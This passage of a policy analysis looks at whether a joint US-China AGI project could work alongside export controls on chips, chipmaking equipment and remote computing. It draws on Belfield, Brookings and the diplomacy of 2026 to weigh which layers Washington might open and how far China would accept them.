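Inspectors could count wafers while China remained a member of the project. If China left, the other members' main response would be to withdraw engineers and parts, and it is uncertain how well that would work. If unserviced machines failed within a year, as some experts expect, the decision to allow a factory in China would be fairly easy to reverse. ChinaTalk's doubts suggest it would be harder, and the United States would have to take the risk before knowing who was right.

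### When a project would need the machines

The pooled-industry design allows members to make chips together in China. The time lag and surplus capacity are reasons not to choose that design, but if members did choose it, China would still need EUV or immersion lithography machines and foreign servicing. Its partners would need permission to share process data controlled under 3E001 and to let American engineers help.

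BIS has licensed machines for specific factories in China before. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix had received approval to bring equipment to their Chinese factories throughout 2026. But those factories are South Korean-owned, and a shared factory that trained Chinese staff on the newest processes would be a far larger concession.

The members could also share a factory outside China, in Arizona or Kumamoto. Chinese companies would own part of it and send engineers to work there. The equipment controls could then stay in force, and the dispute would instead be over what the engineers learned. Alternatively, Chinese companies could take on packaging, which does not require EUV machines. China is already expanding its packaging industry as limits on equipment make it harder to shrink chips further. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid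 EUV curbs*, reports that this expansion has spread from China's largest packaging companies to specialists and start-ups, and that it increasingly targets AI chips.

A worldwide chip shortage would be a better argument for allowing chipmaking equipment into China, since it does not depend on how the members define the project. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated, the largest training runs would approach 10^29 operations around the end of 2028. Such a run would take about 32 million H200s, made from 770,000 wafers, or a year's output from three factories like the first one in Arizona. Newer chips would save fewer wafers than their speed suggests, because a Blackwell B200 uses two large dies. The Chinese sites could also lose access to licensed H200s when the project most needed computing power, because a shortage might leave exporters unable to give the supply certification that BIS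 requires.

ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines a year, so sending some to China would leave fewer for factories elsewhere and would not by itself produce more chips. Sending them would help if the world had enough machines but lacked finished factories, trained staff or electricity, all of which China could supply quickly. The fastest gain would probably come from supplying SMIC's existing production lines with a few immersion lithography machines and a steady flow of parts. This would be a smaller concession than equipping a new EUV factory, but it would still leave China with more chipmaking capacity when the project ended.

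## Whether some layers can be opened while others stay closed

A government could open one layer to a joint project and keep the rest closed. It might, for example, let Chinese members use a data centre in Canada while it went on refusing to let China have lithography machines. This would work only if the layers are as separate in practice as they are on the control list. The case for selective opening has four premises:

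1. The project needs its members to have the use of computing power and a share of the results.
2. Governments can grant that use without handing over hardware.
3. Using the computers does not help China make the things that the controls deny it.
4. China would join on these terms.

The argument needs all four, and the claim about China's consent is the weakest.

### A share of the results

A training run uses finished chips, so the members need computers but not a chip factory. Sharing the results is more contentious. BIS restricts chips largely because of what China could do with the AI models trained on them. If China had a share in AGI, it would gain what the chip controls are meant to delay, even if it never received any hardware.

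In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield argues that rivals can share the International Space Station or the particle physics laboratory CERN because neither has much military use, whereas frontier AI does. Belfield also warns that a rival inside the project could steal the models. The paper proposes that the United States instead build advanced AI with its allies and leading Western companies, following the model of the F-35 fighter programme.

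This plan would reassure China without making it a member. Inspectors could check that the allies were not hiding a training run, and the project could give China edited results of its safety tests. Belfield expects the chip controls to continue, so that China cannot compete at the cutting edge.

Belfield assesses a joint project in a few lines and does not examine a design that limits what Chinese staff can access. But the security rules the paper describes would make such a design hard to run. At many American government facilities, staff must be citizens and must have no close friends or relatives in adversary states, because someone there could threaten them to blackmail the employee. A project that applied this standard could employ almost no scientists from China.

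Supporters of selective opening can answer that the members would decide how much to share. Belfield describes two ways of giving allies a finished model. The project could run the model in one place and answer everyone's queries, or it could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. China could have the query service without the weights, but it might still distil the model, and the project would have to guard its secrets from some of its own members. This arrangement would therefore weaken Belfield's objection but not remove it. Anyone who finds the remaining risk too high has reason to reject the project itself, since no choice of open and closed layers would fix it.

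### Rented computing power as a substitute for chips

A control on one layer achieves little if China can get the same benefit from another. The standard example is Megaspeed, which rented chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department acknowledged this problem when it restricted remote access in November. If Washington granted remote access to a joint project, it would reopen, for some users, a gap it had just closed.

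How much one layer can stand in for another depends on which one a government opens.

| If the United States opened | China could do without | If the access ended, China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to computing power | Chips of its own, while the access lasted | Skills, and any models or data that had left the servers |
| Model weights | Its own large training run | A working copy of the model |
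| Advanced AI chips | Rented computing power | The chips, for some years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Some imported processors, because Huawei could make more | The chips built with it |
| Technical data on chipmaking | Some years of trial and error | The knowledge |
| Chipmaking equipment | In time, imported chips and memory | Factories that could run for decades, if China could service them |

Opening remote access would weaken the chip control a good deal, at least for the project's members, because they could rent chips instead of buying them. It would leave the equipment control as it was, because renting chips, even for ten years, brings a company no closer to making them.

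The project would also differ from Megaspeed in who decides how the computing power is used. A customer that leases a cluster decides what to train on it and keeps the result. In a joint project, the members would agree on the large jobs, the operator could see what was running, and the project would own the finished model. Chinese members would get computing power for common purposes but not for private programmes.

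This reply is incomplete, because the project's computers could free Chinese ones for other work. Suppose a Chinese laboratory owns 10,000 H200s and uses 6,000 of them for experiments and 4,000 to train its own model. If the project takes over the experiments, the laboratory can use all 10,000 for its own model, making its private programme two and a half times as large without importing anything. The effect is limited because the laboratory cannot free more chips than it already has, whereas every chip sold to it would add to its total. Members could limit the effect further by asking each laboratory to report how it used its own clusters, which is much the same inspection that a treaty limit on training would need anyway.

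### Skills that Chinese members would take home

Chinese scientists would learn from the project, and better methods would reduce China's need for the chips it is denied. A company with 10,000 H200s would need eight years for a training run of 10^27 operations. If its staff came home with methods that produced an equally good model from a quarter of the computation, it would need two years. US chip controls would be unchanged, but each chip China already has would do four times as much toward training such a model.

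American law does little to stop this because it barely restricts training methods. Secrecy might not stop it either. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union even though the project had no Soviet members.

The objection still does not refute the premise. Learning to keep a training run stable teaches nothing about etching silicon, so the skills would improve China's models but not its chip factories. Chinese laboratories also learn quickly without a joint project. *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, a February 2026 Brookings commentary, gives the example of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relies entirely on Chinese chips and that Brookings rates close to American models at coding. How much the project would speed up this learning depends on how far ahead the American members were when they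 joined and how many of their best methods were still secret.

The finished model is a bigger problem than the skills. A system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people could work on chip design or help find out why a factory produces so many defective dies. With only permission to send queries, China could use the model to make what the controls deny it. The members could forbid questions about chipmaking, but many useful ones would look like ordinary chemistry or optics. Factories take years to build and tune even with good advice, so the controls on machines would keep some of their effect for a while. The premise that some layers can be opened while others stay closed is safe while the project is still training its models, but it weakens as those models improve.

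### Whether chip sales would keep China dependent

Some people think Washington should open the chip layer too, because a customer that relies on American chips is easier to influence than a competitor that makes its own. Brookings argues that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place. For a joint project, this argument would favour putting H200s in Chinese data centres over giving Chinese members time on chips in other countries.

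Chinese companies will come to depend on American chips only if they want them and Beijing lets them have enough to rely on. The companies mostly do want them, but Beijing has held back most of the H200s that reached Hong Kong. It has reason to, since a country that depends on American chips has to worry about losing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own range of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. Washington would use up this influence by exercising it, because each new American restriction gives Beijing another reason to avoid dependence.

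For now, sales would also hurt Huawei less than the argument requires. Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get, and Chinese companies are short of AI chips, so it can probably sell whatever it makes. Imported H200s therefore add to China's total computing power and displace few Huawei sales. That could change by 2028 if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects.

Brookings argued that the drawbacks of the controls outweighed the benefit of a temporary American lead in chips, because progress in AI had levelled off and superintelligence was not close. AI models have improved quickly since February, which weakens that premise. Brookings also reports the opposite view of Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman, who argued in January that if AI is heading for superintelligence, the United States should tighten controls on every part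 of the chip supply chain.

Neither a long nor a short AGI timeline suits a joint project well. If AGI is far off, governments have little reason to build it together and can treat chip exports as a trade question. If it is near, a joint project has a purpose, but each chip sold to China for its own use is a larger concession.

### What each side asked for in 2026

Beijing may not want computing power on these terms, even if Washington can safely offer it. Using a foreign data centre would not help China build the independent chip industry it wants. Its reason for joining a project may be to end the export controls on chipmaking machines, memory and chips.

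The year's diplomacy offers some evidence. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their private discussions of export controls have not been disclosed, but both governments made requests publicly.

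China's statements were broad. In June its commerce ministry urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practices" and stop discriminatory measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Washington announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The next day the ministry said it firmly opposed the rule, wanted to settle differences through consultation and would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's China policy sparks White House infighting over Nvidia exports*. China did not ask for chipmaking machines or memory by name in any of these statements.

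American requests concerned China's own export controls. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, a group of metals that chip and car makers need, and the disruption threatened factories in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Both sides suspended some of their controls under a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027. After the September summit, the White House said the two governments were still working to bring rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent pressed China to honour its commitments "fully and immediately", according to *Ahead of Trump-Xi meetings, US presses China on trade pledges* (CNA, 2026).

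This record partly supports the fourth premise, because China protested specifically about losing remote access, which selective opening would restore. China's most urgent aim may also be to prevent new controls rather than to lift the older ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Beijing might therefore highly value an American promise of no new controls, together with access to the project's computers.

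Beijing might distrust such a promise because Washington used the November rule to end a practice that BIS had accepted for years. A treaty that limited withdrawal would reassure China, but it would also remove the main reason remote access is safe for Washington to offer.

Chips would matter more to China if the project succeeded. A member's benefit from AGI would depend on how many copies of the system it could run, which would depend on how many chips it had. The project could reserve part of its computing power for each member, but China's share would be located in other countries. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would not want that economy to depend on computers abroad.

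Whether China would accept all this probably depends on what it had to give up. Under Forethought's plan, China could keep a large national programme and join the project as an investor, so losing remote access would hurt but leave that programme running. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban large training runs everywhere outside their consortium. China would then have to stop its own frontier work in return for access that other countries controlled, and it seems unlikely to agree to that without some control over the hardware or a veto over the project.

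### Safety talks and a joint project

The two governments made agreements about AI in 2026, but none was a step towards a joint project. In September they set up a channel for reporting serious incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither side has made clear which incidents would count, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. By his account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

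Rivals can do all of this while building separate models. An incident channel needs no shared cluster, and an exchange of testing methods usually needs no export licence. These talks are closer to a modest version of the exchange design than to any project with a common model. Bessent also said American laboratories must keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails for a similar reason. A joint project would mean sharing with China the lead that both men want to keep.

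The talks show that some cooperation can survive disputes about chips. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes how, in early September, a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added to the uncertainty around the planned AI talks. The summit still went ahead and produced the incident channel. The Shenzhen meeting also took place as planned, three days after the remote-access rule, and the Chinese account of it promised more cooperation on AI. These commitments require little of either country and are useful to both whatever happens to the controls. They are weak evidence that China would put money, scientists and perhaps its own frontier programme into a project while most of the controls stayed in place.

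### Controls as leverage

If China would want more than computing power, Washington must decide whether to offer it. Domino Theory, an online publication, set out the main positions after the May summit. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks China treats America's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States could write the rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also favours tighter controls, arguing that companies in a close race have less time to make their products safe. Bessent has said that Washington would not be having the same discussions with China if it were ahead.

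Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied to Anthropic that a strategy of open denial would make technical talks on safety harder. The November meeting is evidence against the strong version of this claim, since the leaders agreed on military AI within days of a new restriction. It is much weaker evidence against the slower damage that Triolo might have in mind, such as Chinese experts becoming unwilling to discuss their methods.

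Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. These reasons are in some tension. If the controls hardly affect China, the United States loses little by lifting them, but China has little reason to concede much in return. Beijing's protests suggest that the controls still hurt China, so they are worth more to the United States, whether it keeps them or trades them away.

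McGuire and Mallaby use leverage in different senses. McGuire wants a lasting advantage that strengthens the American side in every later negotiation, so he has no reason to give any of it up. Mallaby wants to trade it for something. A joint project requires a trade, so it matters which layer Washington offers. It can offer remote access to computing power for a year, see whether China keeps its promises, and then renew or end it. Chips are a larger concession because China keeps them. Lithography machines are an incentive only until they arrive, after which the United States has little left to withhold except engineers and spare parts. The most sensible order would therefore start with computing power and leave the machines until last, if they were included at all.

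The two countries could also replace the American controls with common rules. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed that Trump and Xi sign a treaty against unsafe AI, which would restrict development only when models came close to threatening the world. AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe, and the governments would enforce their decisions by controlling computing power "on equal terms" instead of through today's unilateral controls. The article does not say whether equal terms would extend to chipmaking machines. Equal terms would not have to, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members buy chips under inspection and still allow the United States to veto sales of machines.

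Such a treaty would require American laboratories to accept the same inspections and limits as Chinese ones, which selective opening would not. It would also need political support in the United States. China Money Network reported that William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats in the Congress that meets in January to push for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.
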